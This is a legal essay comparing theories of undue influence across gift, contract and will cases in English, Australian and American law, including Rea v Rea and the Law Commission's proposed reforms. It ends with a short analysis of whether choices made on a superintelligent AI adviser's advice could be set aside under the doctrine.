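Bigwood's treatment of duress illustrates such a theory. A judge should first decide whether the pressure was illegitimate, given each side's legal rights, and only then ask whether it compelled the other party to agree. Pressure does not become illegitimate merely because its target had no reasonable alternative. The majority in *Thorne* did not require this first step for undue influence.

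A wrong also does not have to involve bad faith. A builder might sincerely tell a client that he cannot finish the job at the agreed price and must have more money. Bigwood would still treat the demand as illegitimate, because the client has a right to the work at that price. If undue influence works the same way, an influencer who meant well could still have misused their influence by falling short of what they owed.

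The wrongdoing view explains why this particular recipient should lose the property, and it doesn't cast doubt on the choice of a patient who does whatever her surgeon advises. It also avoids the odd result that excellent advice is easier to challenge than mediocre advice. But it fits *Allcard* and *Hammond* badly, because the judges in both cases accepted that an innocent recipient could lose. If Miss Skinner and Mrs Osborn misused their influence just by accepting such large gifts, "misuse" would mean little more than receiving them.

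This view also makes it harder to say how undue influence differs from unconscionable conduct. LSJ's *Elder law succession August 2024* (2024) describes *Rydzewski v Rydzewski* (2024), in which a woman of ninety-two transferred three Sydney properties, worth $1.97 million in total, for a dollar each to the daughter-in-law and granddaughter she lived with. The solicitor acted for both sides and did not warn her that the transfers would cost $75,180 in stamp duty, which she could have avoided by leaving the properties in her will. Justice Richmond found that the recipients knew she could not properly protect her own interests and had exploited this. He then found undue influence "for essentially the same reasons". A supporter of the wrongdoing view can answer that undue influence still helps claimants with proof, because a court can infer it without finding that the recipient knew of any special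 weakness. That is a real difference, but it concerns evidence rather than the reason for relief.

### *Odorizzi* and the signs of overpersuasion

A stronger party can also put improper pressure on someone who does not particularly trust them. In *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966), decided by the California Court of Appeal, the claimant was Donald Odorizzi, an elementary school teacher whom police had arrested in June 1964 on charges of homosexual activity. By his account, he had just been questioned, booked and released on bail, and had not slept for forty hours, when the district's superintendent and his school's principal came to his apartment. They told him that they wanted to help, that he should resign immediately, and that there was no time to see a lawyer. If he refused, the district would dismiss him and publicise the arrest, but if he resigned, it would keep the matter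 quiet and he could still find work elsewhere. He signed the resignation. The criminal charges were dismissed in July, and in September the district refused to take him back.

The trial court dismissed Odorizzi's claim without hearing evidence. On appeal, Justice Fleming agreed that he had no case in duress, because school officials had a legal duty to start dismissal proceedings and may say in good faith that they intend to. Odorizzi also had no case in fraud or mistake, and he had not shown a relationship of trust, since an employer and an employee who are negotiating the end of a job each look after their own interests. But what he described could amount to undue influence if true, so the court let that claim proceed.

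Justice Fleming analysed undue influence as excessive pressure on someone who is unduly susceptible to it. The susceptibility can be temporary, as with exhaustion or grief. He also thought that more of one element could make up for less of the other: ordinary pressure on a weakened person and extraordinary pressure on a normal one are equally uneven matches. He admitted that judges had seldom considered excessive strength, because few decisions had gone against people who persuaded without misrepresenting anything. To help identify it, he listed seven signs that tend to accompany overpersuasion:

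- the parties discuss the transaction at an unusual or inappropriate time
- they complete it in an unusual place
- the dominant side insists on finishing at once
- it puts extreme emphasis on the harm that delay would do
- several people work on one person
- that person has no outside adviser present
- the dominant side says there is no time to consult a lawyer or financial adviser

Several signs together may show that the pressure was excessive, though one alone proves little. Justice Fleming cited a Michigan case in which a property broker arrived at Mrs McNutt's house at one in the morning with four other people. He wanted her to sign an agreement to pay him commission if the county took her land for an airport, and told her that the scheme would collapse if she waited until daylight. The court held the agreement invalid.

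Justice Fleming also described how the district could have sought the same resignation properly. The superintendent could have called Odorizzi to his office a day or two later, explained the law and the choice he faced, told him he was free to consult anyone he liked, and asked for his answer the next day. Odorizzi would then have had little to complain of, even though the threat to his career would have been the same, because the wrong was in how the officials sought the resignation. By contrast, a shopper who buys a dress on impulse must keep it even if the saleswoman used all her wiles.

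*Odorizzi* is a decision about whether a claim could go to trial, so nobody had yet proved what happened in the apartment. Its list of signs is still useful, because witnesses can usually say who came, when, and what they demanded. But the signs all concern haste or isolation, and slow influence within a trusting relationship may involve very little haste. Mr Pritler, for example, spent nearly a year thinking about his gift while Mrs Osborn changed the subject.

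In *Undoing Undue Influence*, Boyle (2024) goes further and proposes dropping the influenced person's vulnerability from the test. She argues that inquiries into that person's state of mind have caused problems in several kinds of contract case and let in judges' subjective views. A test of conduct alone would be easier to apply to Odorizzi's visitors. But courts would have to distinguish them from a pushy saleswoman without relying on the fact that Odorizzi had not slept, and part of what the visitors did wrong was choosing to visit him then.

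### *Johnson v Buttress* and preventive justice

Sometimes nobody can establish what the stronger party did. In the High Court of Australia's *Johnson v. Buttress* (1936), the giver was John Buttress, an excitable labourer of about sixty-seven who could not write his name and had relied on his wife for help with any kind of business. She died in December 1930. Within four months he had made a will in favour of his stepson's child, another in favour of his sister and niece, and a third leaving everything to Mary Johnson, a relative of his wife who had been kind to her in her last illness.

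In April 1931 Mrs Johnson took him to her own solicitor's office, where he transferred his cottage to her. The cottage was almost all he had, and he lived on the rent from it. The managing clerk asked whether he understood that she was paying nothing. He said she had been very good to his wife and he was very fond of her. Nobody advised him. He spent most of his remaining years on land she held in the mountains, first in a tent and then in a shack, clearing the ground while the Johnsons sent him the rent from the cottage. After his death in 1934 his son sued to recover the cottage.

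All five judges of the High Court of Australia held that the transfer could not stand, but Justice Starke gave a different reason from the rest. He doubted that Buttress had a special relationship with Mrs Johnson of the kind that raises a presumption of undue influence, though he thought the trial judge could properly infer that she had put unfair pressure on him. His reasoning follows the wrongdoing view, and it depends on a court being willing to draw that inference.

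Justice Dixon was not willing to infer that Mrs Johnson had misused her influence. He thought the facts did not rule out that Buttress had understood the transfer and made it out of gratitude, or because he hoped she would look after him. If Buttress's son had needed to prove that she had improperly used her influence, he would have lost. But Buttress had come to depend on her, so she had to justify the gift, and she had not done so. Chief Justice Latham also said that nobody had proved undue influence against her. In his view, the transfer was set aside because of a general policy of "preventing the possible abuse of relations of trust and confidence".

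Dixon explained why the burden should fall on the person who gains. Someone whose judgment another person depends on must use that position only in the other's interest. He thought this duty had some of the characteristics of that owed by a fiduciary, who is legally bound to act for another and may not profit from the position without informed consent. The recipient also knows more than anyone else about how the gift came about, and chose to accept something that might well have come from an abuse of trust. The two people are so close that an outsider can hardly disentangle the giver's motives.

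The American judge Joseph Story had already called this approach "preventive justice" in his treatise on equity, in a passage that Bigwood quotes. Preventive justice removes the incentive to commit a wrong by denying the transaction legal protection, whereas courts that only provide remedies correct a wrong after someone has committed it. The aim is to avoid exposing people to temptations that might prove "too strong for their virtue". Lord Justice Bowen said in *Allcard* that the rule placed a fetter on the conscience of the recipient and did not limit what the giver could do. Miss Allcard could give away everything she owned, but Miss Skinner was free to keep it only if Miss Allcard had been able to take outside advice.

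The strictness of this approach depends on what the recipient has to prove. Stapleton, in an essay for the University of New Brunswick's law journal, includes under constructive fraud those transactions that raise only "a presumption of wrong", where the party who benefits must prove innocence. *Johnson* requires more than innocence. Dixon said that the gift must be the independent act of someone exercising free judgment on information as full as the recipient's. If proof of honesty were enough, the preventive view would be the wrongdoing view with the burden reversed. The stricter rule is practical because a dishonest recipient can give the same account of their motives as an honest one, and the person who could contradict it is often dead. Sending the giver to an independent lawyer beforehand costs little and is easy to verify.

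The preventive view therefore explains *Hammond* and *Allcard* without implying that anyone did wrong. Its weakness is that it relies on people knowing the rule. Solicitors and trustees can be expected to know that they should not accept a client's house without sending the client elsewhere for advice. A neighbour who cooks for an old man probably doesn't know this, so the rule cannot remove her temptation. In cases like hers, the rule mostly redistributes property after the event, sometimes against the giver's real wishes. Lord Justice Bowen's distinction is also less satisfactory for a giver who refuses all outside advice, since she is free to make the gift but nobody can safely accept it.

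### Bigwood's criticism of *Wu v Wu*

The Court of Appeal of the Australian Capital Territory had to choose between these explanations in *Wu v Wu*, where a husband who deferred to his wife had joined her in giving their home to a daughter. The husband lost at trial but won on appeal. Bigwood argues that the appeal court failed to choose.

Mrs Wu had taken nothing for herself and had given up her own interest in the house, so she hardly seems like someone who abused trust for gain. The judges held that her husband deferred to her so much that she had a duty to act in his interests when dealing with his property. According to LSJ, they said he had needed advice on whether giving away his only significant asset was in his own interests, considered separately from his wife's. A preventive rule must also allow property to be taken back from even an innocent recipient who paid nothing, since influencers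 could otherwise direct the property of people who depended on them to anyone they favoured. Accounts of the case differ on whether the court also found unconscionable conduct. LSJ reports that it did, while Bigwood, who also had the court's second judgment, says the court did not need to decide that claim.

Bigwood objects that the judges' reasons are inconsistent, though he does not complain about the result. They said the presumption exists to prevent the possible abuse of trust, whether or not anyone has done wrong, which is the approach in *Johnson*. They also said influence is undue only if the stronger party takes improper advantage of it. Two paragraphs later, they said the doctrine focuses on the quality of the weaker party's consent. Bigwood asks why a doctrine's focus should differ from its basis.

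That question has a better answer than he allows. The purpose of a rule often differs from what a court has to examine when applying it. A speed limit exists to prevent accidents, but a driver breaks it by driving too fast, whether or not anyone crashes. Similarly, a court can require free and informed consent to prevent abuse, and then spend most of its time examining the consent. Dixon's judgment in *Johnson* has this structure.

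The requirement of improper advantage is harder to defend. If a claimant must show that someone misused their influence, the rule is no longer preventive. The judges added that improper advantage need not involve moral turpitude, but they still described it as a use someone made of the relationship. They also said that only the evidential burden passed to Angela, and concluded that undue influence had been "established". Under the approach in *Johnson*, Mr Wu had to establish only a risk of it. Bigwood found that the judges did not closely follow that approach in deciding the case.

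Bigwood also doubts that the judges in *Wu* were still free to take that approach. They distinguished *Thorne* as a case of actual undue influence, in which the High Court had no occasion to discuss the policy behind the presumption. Bigwood replies that the *Thorne* majority treated actual and presumed undue influence as the same thing, which a claimant can prove by direct or indirect evidence. The majority described the presumption, including the one in *Johnson*, as an inference from common experience. Although they refused to presume influence between engaged couples, their account of the presumption would have applied to that category too if they had kept it. He thinks that they probably misread *Johnson*, but that a lower court cannot disregard what they said and the High Court cannot return to the older approach without admitting the mistake.

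He is probably right about what the majority meant. It is less certain whether their remarks bound the judges in *Wu*, because Ms Thorne won on direct evidence and the High Court did not need a theory of the presumption to decide her case. Mr Wu would have won on either approach, but on Dixon's reading of the evidence, Buttress's son could win only if the law did not require him to prove misuse.

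### Chen-Wishart's relational account

Mindy Chen-Wishart, a contract lawyer at Oxford, thinks the debate over whether undue influence is about impaired consent or wrongdoing leaves out the relationship itself. *Identifying Norms in the Parent-Child Relationship*, an essay that adopts her account, summarises it as a defence of relationships of influence as valuable social forms. People need parents, carers and advisers they can trust without constant suspicion. Each kind of relationship has implicit norms about how the parties should behave and what outcomes are acceptable, and on this account courts intervene to uphold those norms.

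This account makes *Hammond* easier to explain. An old man who depends on a neighbour may naturally want to reward her, perhaps generously. But a gift of nearly all his savings is more than most people would accept between neighbours, even if it was his idea. We can say this without deciding that Mrs Osborn was wicked or that Mr Pritler could not think for himself. The account also fits Lord Justice Lindley's test, since it is hard to say whether ordinary motives explain a gift without knowing what is ordinary in that relationship.

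It is less clear whose norms count. Miss Allcard's sisterhood expected her to give up all her property, so by its norms nothing had gone wrong. The Wus' settled practice was for Mrs Wu to make the financial decisions. In both cases the judges applied a standard from outside the relationship. Chen-Wishart's supporters can say that the relevant norms are those that make this type of relationship worth having, not those a particular couple or convent has adopted. But then a judge has to decide what makes a marriage or a religious community worthwhile, and people disagree about that more than about whether someone lied.

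### An honest adviser who gains

An accountant has managed a widow's finances for fifteen years, and she trusts him completely. She owns an orchard that loses money every year, and he has searched for a buyer for a year without success. He owns the land next to it and could make the orchard profitable. He honestly concludes that she should give it to him before the losses use up her savings, and he tells her so, including what he expects to earn from it. The advice is good. She says that he has never been wrong and signs the transfer without reading his figures.

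The table gives the likely verdict on this gift and on two variations. In one, the orchard goes to the widow's nephew, who also has land nearby, and the accountant gains nothing. In the other, the accountant hides the fact that a buyer has finally come forward, but the widow studies everything he does show her and decides for herself.

| Theory | The accountant gains and is candid | The nephew gains | The accountant hides a buyer, but she decides for herself |
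|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongdoing | Stands | Stands | Set aside |
| Preventive | Set aside | Probably stands | Set aside |
| Relational | Probably set aside | Probably stands | Set aside |
| Impaired consent | Set aside | Set aside | Stands |

On the wrongdoing view, the candid accountant keeps the orchard because he told his client what he stood to gain and did not put his interests ahead of hers. A client's gift of land to her accountant calls for explanation, but here the explanation is that the orchard was ruining her.

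The accountant loses the gift on the preventive view, because it was substantial, the widow depended on him, and he cannot show that she made an informed judgment of her own. A defender of this view would add that a dishonest accountant could have produced the same figures, and that an afternoon with another accountant might have protected them both. He also loses it on the impaired-consent view, because the widow did not make up her own mind, which would be true even if he had gained nothing.

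The relational verdict depends on him being her accountant. Clients expect a professional adviser to send them to someone else for advice before taking their property, even when the deal is good. If he were her brother and farmed next door, the same gift might look like an ordinary family arrangement. This difference matters less under the preventive view, since a brother she trusted completely would also have to justify the gift.

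In the version with the hidden buyer, the accountant was not candid, and the widow had less information than he did. But she did not depend on his judgment, so a strict follower of Birks and Chin would have to say that her claim belongs under another doctrine, such as misrepresentation.

The nephew's case is the hardest for the preventive view. An accountant who gains nothing has no obvious temptation for the law to remove, and Dixon placed the burden on a person in a position of influence who takes a substantial gift. *Wu* shows that a court may still undo a gift to someone other than the influencer. But Angela was the favoured daughter, and a parent can be tempted to enrich a favourite almost as easily as herself. If the accountant has never met the nephew, he lacks that temptation too, and a court that set the gift aside would have to rely on the widow's failure to decide for herself.

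## Wills: proof of coercion, and the case for abolishing the doctrine

If the widow had left the orchard to her accountant in her will, most of these disagreements would not have mattered in an English court. If she had given it to him in her lifetime, he would have had to show that she had made the gift freely, because she trusted him and the gift was so large. But to defeat a legacy for undue influence, her relatives would have to prove that he had coerced her. The will would stand even if he had asked for the orchard, argued for it and reminded her of his fifteen years of service, as long as she had come to want what it said.

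Judges take the test from *Hall v Hall* (1868), which asks whether pressure overpowered a person's will without convincing their judgment. Sir James Wilde, later Lord Penzance, told the jury that a testator, the person making the will, "may be led but not driven". A beneficiary may appeal to affection, pity or gratitude for past services. But pressure can invalidate a will even without force or threats, and Sir James gave the example of demands that a testator gives in to "for the sake of peace and quiet".

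In *Wingrove v Wingrove* (1885), Sir James Hannen told the jury that they might disapprove of whatever had persuaded the testator and still have to uphold the will. He said influence was undue only if the testator, when free to speak, would say "this is not my wish, but I must do it". How much pressure this takes depends on the person. Someone in the last hours of life may be so weak that merely talking to them about the will exhausts them into agreeing. The challenger must prove that the influencer used his power to overbear the testator, not just that he had it, and that the will was the result.

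This test is closer to the wrongdoing view than to Birks and Chin's. A testator who does whatever her son suggests decides no more independently than someone who makes a lifetime gift in the same way, but her will is valid if her son convinced her without coercing her.

In *Parfitt v Lawless*, Lord Penzance gave a practical reason for the difference. Someone who accepts a gift takes part in the transaction and can explain it, while someone named in a will may have known nothing about it. A testator also gives up nothing while alive and can change the will at any time before death. If Mr Pritler had left Mrs Osborn his savings by will, he could have used them until he died. And people commonly leave property to those they have trusted and depended on, so a presumption based on trust and dependence would cast doubt on many ordinary wills.

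These reasons apply more strongly to some wills than to others. A beneficiary who found the solicitor and sat in on the meeting knows how the will came about. The freedom to change a will also does little to protect someone who stays under the same influence until death.

Coercion is hard to prove as well. The chief witness, the testator, is dead, and the person who knows most about what happened is usually the one accused. In the Court of Appeal's *Rita Rea v Remo Rea & Ors* (2024), Lord Justice Newey drew the older authorities together and accepted that a court can infer coercion from circumstantial evidence, and that the challenger has to show only that coercion is more likely than not. But he thought judges should commonly start by treating undue influence as inherently improbable, because beneficiaries are less likely to resort to coercion than to rely on affection, gratitude or persuasion.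 The challenge fails if another explanation is just as likely.

Lord Justice Newey cited Lord Hoffmann's remark that it takes better evidence to show that an animal in Regent's Park was a lioness than that it was an Alsatian. Baroness Hale later pointed out that this changes if the animal was beside the lions' enclosure and the door was open. Lord Justice Newey's comparison covers all beneficiaries, most of whom are never accused of anything. Coercion may be less rare in the much smaller group of wills in which a frail person has cut out most of her family in favour of her carer.

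### *Rea v Rea*

Anna Rea was eighty-five, hard of hearing and in a wheelchair when she made a new will in December 2015. Her daughter Rita had moved in after Anna's heart attack in 2009 and become her main carer. Anna's 1986 will would have divided everything equally among her four children. The new will left Rita the house in south London, Anna's only substantial asset, and divided the rest among all four. It also stated that Anna's sons had not helped with her care.

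Rita made the appointment with the solicitor, Savita Sukul, who tried to exclude her from the first meeting. Anna insisted that Rita stay. Anna said that her sons had abandoned her and that the house should go to Rita, and she refused when Rita suggested leaving something to the grandchildren. What Anna said about her sons worried Mrs Sukul enough that she asked Anna's doctor to assess her. He asked Anna whether anyone was pressuring her, and she told him that it was her house and her wish. Anna signed the will at a second meeting, without Rita.

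The sons learned of the will only after Anna died the following July. The dispute went through two trials and three appeals. At the second trial, in 2023, Judge Hodge found that Anna had the mental capacity to make the will and understood it, but that Rita had coerced her. He admitted that this might seem surprising, given the evidence of the solicitor and the doctor. He relied on eight circumstances in combination:

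- Anna's frailty, in contrast to Rita's forceful personality
- Anna's almost complete dependence on Rita
- Rita's account of how the new will came about, which he disbelieved
- the timing, within days of two sons giving up their share of Anna's care
- Rita's part in arranging the will
- the terms of the will, including a declaration in words that he thought were Rita's
- Anna's apparent belief that Rita had nothing, when Rita owned a flat with about £186,000 of equity
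- the silence about the will until Anna was dead

The Court of Appeal reversed his decision and upheld the will. According to the summary in Law Journals, the appeal judges thought he had given too little weight to the witnesses who saw no reason to suspect coercion, including Mrs Sukul. Persuasion explained Rita's silence just as well as coercion did. The circumstances as a whole were equally consistent with Anna changing her will of her own accord or because Rita encouraged her to.

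Several of Judge Hodge's points fit persuasion as well as they fit coercion. A woman angry with her sons for giving up her care has a reason to change her will within days without being forced. Rita's false account is harder to explain. But Judge Hodge had himself considered whether she was lying to strengthen her claim to a house her mother had freely left her, and people with good claims sometimes lie to improve them.

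If Anna had transferred the house to Rita that December instead, her dependence would have counted for much more. Rita would have had to show that gratitude explained the gift or that her mother had decided independently. She might still have won, since Mrs Sukul was an independent solicitor who saw Anna alone before she signed. But Rita would have had to explain the gift, and Judge Hodge thought her an unreliable witness.

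Challengers occasionally succeed. Today's Wills and Probate describes *Schrader v Schrader* (2013), in which a vulnerable woman left her house to Nick, the son she depended on. Nick was forceful, had helped prepare the will and later tried to distance himself from it, and the reason given for leaving him the house was inaccurate. The court restored her earlier will. The facts are uncomfortably close to those in *Rea*. The Gazette's *Wills and undue influence* describes a case with stronger evidence. Ceri Jones's mother signed a will without a lawyer or doctor involved. Jones denied helping to prepare it, despite evidence that she had, and afterwards further distanced her mother from family, friends, social workers and the police. The judge found that Jones had overcome her mother's volition.

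### The Law Commission's proposal

In *Modernising Wills Law* (2025), the Law Commission, an independent body that recommends legal reforms to the government, proposed making coercion easier to prove. It thought the present law does not adequately protect vulnerable people from financial abuse. Coercion often happens in private, and a court with only circumstantial evidence is likely to conclude that the influencer merely persuaded the testator.

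Clause 15 of the Commission's draft Bill would apply once there was evidence giving reasonable grounds to suspect undue influence. The court would have to consider any evidence about three matters, and could consider others:

- what the alleged influencer did in relation to the making of the will
- any relationship of influence between that person and the testator
- the circumstances in which the testator made the will

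The court could then find undue influence unless the person defending the will proved otherwise on the balance of probabilities. The definition of undue influence would stay the same, because the Bill adopts the formula from *Hall v Hall*. A beneficiary who had convinced the testator would therefore still keep the legacy.

The Commission describes this as a shift in the evidential burden, but the draft clause goes further than the presumption in *Etridge*, under which a claimant still loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. Under clause 15, a beneficiary who showed only that persuasion was as likely as coercion would not have proved the contrary. The Court of Appeal saw the evidence in *Rea* as balanced in this way. Rita's brothers could probably have shown reasonable grounds for suspicion, so the clause would have allowed, but not required, a judge to decide against her on evidence that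 was not enough in 2024.

The draft Bill would also define the separate requirement that the testator knew and approved of the will's contents. The Commission was concerned that people tended to challenge wills on this ground when they actually suspected undue influence. A testator would meet the requirement by understanding that they were making a will and what its content and broad effect were. Separating the two grounds is sensible, but without clause 15 it would leave some challengers worse off, because they would lose an indirect way to challenge a will for undue influence and would still find coercion hard to prove.

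British Columbia already has a stricter rule. Hull & Hull's *Law Commission Recommends Reversing the Onus of Proof for Undue Influence* explains that a challenger there only has to show that the testator depended on the alleged influencer, or that the relationship had the potential for domination. The person defending the will must then disprove undue influence. Rita would have had that burden just because her mother depended on her.

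The English proposal is not yet law. In its initial response, the UK Government called the existing law outdated but said that reform must not compromise existing freedoms or the protection of elderly and vulnerable people. On 30 June 2026 the justice minister Sarah Sackman told the House of Commons that the government was "taking our time" (transcript in Westminster Brief, *Modernising Wills*, 2026). In the autumn Lord Foster, who chairs the House of Lords justice and home affairs committee, complained to her about the delay. Ministers had by then twice promised to respond "in due course" (Rose, *Peers pressure government over electronic wills inaction*, 2026). She replied that work was "actively progressing" and that a formal response would come "as soon as possible" (Rose, *Minister drops major hint on allowing electronic wills*, 25 November 2026). Their exchange was mostly about electronic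 wills, and she made no commitment on undue influence.

### Burdens and incentives in America

American courts, unlike English ones, are willing to presume undue influence in the making of a will. In most states, according to the law professors David Horton and Reid Weisbord in the ACTEC Foundation podcast *The New Undue Influence*, the challenger must first prove that the alleged wrongdoer had a confidential relationship with the testator and that suspicious circumstances surrounded the will. The burden of persuasion then passes to the person defending the will. Courts automatically treat some relationships, such as lawyer and client, as confidential. Otherwise the challenger has to prove what the relationship was like, and the testator is no longer alive to describe it.

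Section 8.3 of the *Restatement (Third) of Property*, an influential statement of American law, uses the same two elements. It places a lighter burden on the person defending the will, who has to produce evidence but does not take on the burden of persuasion. The suspicious circumstances it lists include the testator's weakness, the alleged wrongdoer's part in preparing the will, haste or secrecy, a lack of independent advice, and a disposition that a reasonable person would regard as unnatural, unjust or unfair.

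California goes further and presumes fraud or undue influence when a dependent adult leaves property to a care custodian in a document signed during the period of care or within ninety days of it (Probate Code, section 21380). To keep the property, the carer must rebut the presumption by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the balance of probabilities. The presumption does not apply if an independent lawyer has counselled the testator privately and certified that the gift was not the product of undue influence. Close relatives are also exempt, as are some friends who provide care unpaid. The exemption for relatives is hard to justify if the presumption is meant to protect against abuse, since Rita Rea, Nick Schrader and Ceri Jones were each a child of the testator.

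Horton and Weisbord examine how such laws affect people's incentives. Under the older rules, someone who coerces a testator has little to lose. They inherit if nobody sues. A lawsuit may leave them paying for their own defence, though some courts have let even unsuccessful defenders recover their costs from the estate. The challenger usually pays their own legal costs. California now allows civil claims for elder abuse by undue influence, and a person who commits it in bad faith can owe double damages and the other side's legal fees. When legislators considered the double damages in 2013, the State Bar's trusts and estates section objected that the measure would make bitter family disputes even harder to settle.

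To test this, Horton and Weisbord collected 6,817 probate and trust matters from California by hand. Only 175 were undue influence cases at trial level, and 100 of those included a claim under one of the newer laws. They had expected more such claims, since it is hard to imagine anyone committing undue influence in good faith. Nine cases reached a verdict. Judges decided eight of them without a jury, and the alleged wrongdoer won all eight. Nobody in the sample recovered double damages or any of the other new remedies.

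The effect appeared in the settlements. The parties settled 121 of the cases, and Horton and Weisbord could read the terms of 57 because Californian courts have to approve most settlements. For each of the 57, they calculated a success rate by dividing the amount the challenger received by the amount the challenger would have received by winning at trial. A challenger who could have won $400,000 and settled for $100,000 would have a success rate of 25 per cent. The rate was higher in cases with a claim under the newer laws, and the difference was statistically significant.

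Horton and Weisbord conclude that the laws make challenges more valuable without necessarily encouraging frivolous ones or crushing defendants. The State Bar's fear that cases would not settle looks exaggerated. It is less certain that the laws caused the higher payments, because the claims were not assigned at random, and lawyers with stronger evidence may be more likely to allege bad faith. A larger settlement is also good only if the person paying it did something wrong, and an innocent carer might pay more too, to avoid a trial that could cost her double.

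### Spivack's case for abolition

Some American scholars think the doctrine should be abolished. Spivack (2010), in *Why the Testamentary Doctrine of Undue Influence Should Be Abolished*, opens with a case that seems to count strongly against her argument. Rose Lakatosh was elderly, lived alone and saw little of her family when Roger Jacobs befriended her in 1988. He visited at least once a day, drove her to appointments and helped around the house. Within months she gave him a power of attorney at his suggestion. She also made a will, drafted by his second cousin, that left him all but $1,000 of her $268,000 estate. Jacobs used the power of attorney to transfer $128,565 of her money to himself and a girlfriend. By 1990 Lakatosh was living in squalor, and that June she revoked the power of attorney. After her death in 1993, a Pennsylvania court refused to uphold the will.

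Spivack replies that the doctrine did nothing for Lakatosh while Jacobs was robbing her. The relatives who benefited had left her on her own, whereas Jacobs had kept her company for a time, and she had called him an "angel of mercy". A court could also have rejected the will on other grounds, since Lakatosh had a weakened intellect and believed, for example, that her nephew was trying to kill her. Even if no other ground had worked, Spivack would rather let Jacobs inherit than keep a doctrine that causes more injustice than it prevents.

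Spivack's historical objection is that common law courts adopted a doctrine that did not suit them. A judge in Chancery decided both the facts and the law, examined the particular bargain closely, and bound only the parties. In the common law courts, she argues, this inquiry turned into an abstract search for free will. She also traces a much older concern with keeping property in the family. Roman law let disinherited children attack a parent's will on the pretence that the parent had been insane, and Spivack thinks talk of free will now serves as a similar pretence. This history is a reason to examine how courts use the doctrine, but it cannot show that the modern rule is bad.

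Spivack's psychological objection is that the doctrine falsely assumes that people decide alone, when most of us make decisions within relationships of mutual dependence. She uses Aquinas's view that even an act done out of fear is voluntary in the strict sense. A man who hands his watch to an armed mugger chooses to lose the watch and keep his life. Aristotle said something similar of sailors who throw their goods overboard in a storm. Spivack argues that if these are choices, searching for a will that is purely the testator's own is futile.

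This is a good objection to some of what judges say about overborne wills, but it hardly weakens Hannen's test in *Wingrove*. The man with the watch did choose to hand it over, and he is still entitled to get it back because of how the mugger got it. Likewise, a testator who says "this is not my wish, but I must do it" has chosen to sign, but the document does not record what she wants, which is a good reason not to enforce it. The objection is more serious for Birks and Chin's theory of gifts, which depends on some way of measuring how independently a person decided.

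Spivack's strongest objection is that the doctrine is so vague that judges and jurors fall back on their own ideas of a proper will. She builds on Melanie Leslie, who argued in 1996 that courts praise testamentary freedom while striking down wills that offend social norms, and on Ray Madoff, who argued in 1997 that the doctrine exists to keep wealth in families. Jurors readily see dependence between husband and wife as normal because it resembles their own lives, but they are more likely to see dependence on a friend or an unmarried partner as domination. Unconventional wills need the protection of testamentary freedom more than conventional ones, which few people want to overturn.

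The Mississippi case *In re Will of Moses* (1969) illustrates the critics' objection. Fannie Moses left most of her property to Clarence Holland, a younger man who was her lover and had also been her lawyer. An independent lawyer drafted the will. The court still struck it down because this lawyer had written down her wishes without advising her about leaving her property to a man in Holland's position, though a wife leaving everything to her husband would have needed no such advice.

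### What abolition would leave unprotected

Horton and Weisbord's data give some reason to think this has changed since then. They found no meaningful link between the outcomes of the cases they studied and the parties' relationship to the deceased, and concluded that judges and juries no longer seem to use the doctrine to protect families. But with only nine verdicts, eight of them from judges, the sample is weak evidence of how a jury would treat a will like Mrs Moses's. Most of the cases settled, and those outcomes are some evidence because settlements depend on what lawyers expect a court to do. The cases also come from a single state.

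There is no reliable count of how often people coerce testators, partly because successful coercion leaves little evidence. *Ultramodern Undue Influence*, Simmons's (2023) review of an article by Horton and Weisbord, quotes their account of several alarming late-life weddings. Two took place in secret, one less than a week before the property owner died, and another two days before officials found that the owner lacked mental capacity. In England, marriage automatically revokes an earlier will, so someone who marries a vulnerable person can inherit most of the estate without coercing them into making a new will. The Law Commission also wants to abolish that rule.

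Spivack would protect elderly people through better detection of crime and stricter requirements for making a will. If legislators want to protect families, she says, they should openly guarantee relatives a share of the estate. She makes a good point that the doctrine comes too late for the victim, though California's civil claim for elder abuse partly answers it by letting victims sue while still alive. But her argument that other rules would catch the worst cases depends on victims being as confused as Rose Lakatosh. Anna Rea's sons also argued that she lacked capacity, that she did not know and approve of the will, and that Rita had deliberately turned her against them with lies. Judge Hodge rejected all three arguments. If Rita had bullied a clear-headed woman into signing, only undue influence could have helped the sons. Today's Wills and Probate adds that English courts have been narrowing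 the other grounds of challenge in a series of cases.

Much of the critics' case is also about the American presumption and has less force against the English test. English judges must uphold a will they find foolish or shocking if the testator meant it. The Law Commission's proposal would bring some of the American risk to England, because a judge could decide against a beneficiary on suspicion and an unconvincing answer. But the three matters in clause 15 concern how the testator came to make the will, not whether its contents seem unnatural or unfair. This improves on the *Restatement*'s list, which encourages the prejudice that Leslie and Madoff describe. However, the court may consider other matters as well, so a judge surprised by a legacy to a lover could still count it as a ground for suspicion.

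## Which choices made on AI advice the doctrine could reach

A superintelligent adviser is an AI system far better than any human at judging what to do and at persuading people to do it. Such an adviser would have more sway over its users than any confessor or solicitor. The cases on gifts and contracts therefore seem to support an argument that every choice made on its advice is open to challenge:

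1. People who consult the adviser know that it judges better than they do on almost everything, so it has ascendancy over all of them.
2. Courts presume that doctors and solicitors have influence over their patients and clients. The gap between the adviser and its users is far wider, so courts should presume influence here too.
3. Anyone defending a choice made under that influence must show that the user decided independently, usually by pointing to independent advice. No other adviser is good enough to free a user from a superintelligent one, so nobody can ever show this.
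4. A court can therefore undo any choice that a user makes on the adviser's advice.

The argument holds only if the AI system, or the operator that offers it to users, can legally be an influencer. This is doubtful but assumed here.

Even in a relationship of trust, a court presumes undue influence only if the transaction also calls for explanation. In *Etridge*, Lord Nicholls thought it would be "absurd" to presume it from the relationship alone, and the rest of the House of Lords supported him. Buying running shoes that an AI adviser recommends calls for no more explanation than a patient agreeing to pay her doctor's bill.

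Lord Justice Nourse had questioned whether claimants should have to meet this requirement in one of the cases that went to the House of Lords with Mrs Etridge's. If the House had dropped it, people would have had to defend every dealing within a relationship of influence, and the argument about AI advice would be much stronger.

The comparison with doctors and solicitors is also weakened by the fact that courts do not presume an adviser has influence just because the adviser knows more. They do not normally presume that bankers have influence over their customers, even though bankers know more about money than most customers do. A user might therefore have to prove that he trusted the AI system or depended on it. Many users could, but someone who puts the same question to three AI systems and argues with all of them probably could not.

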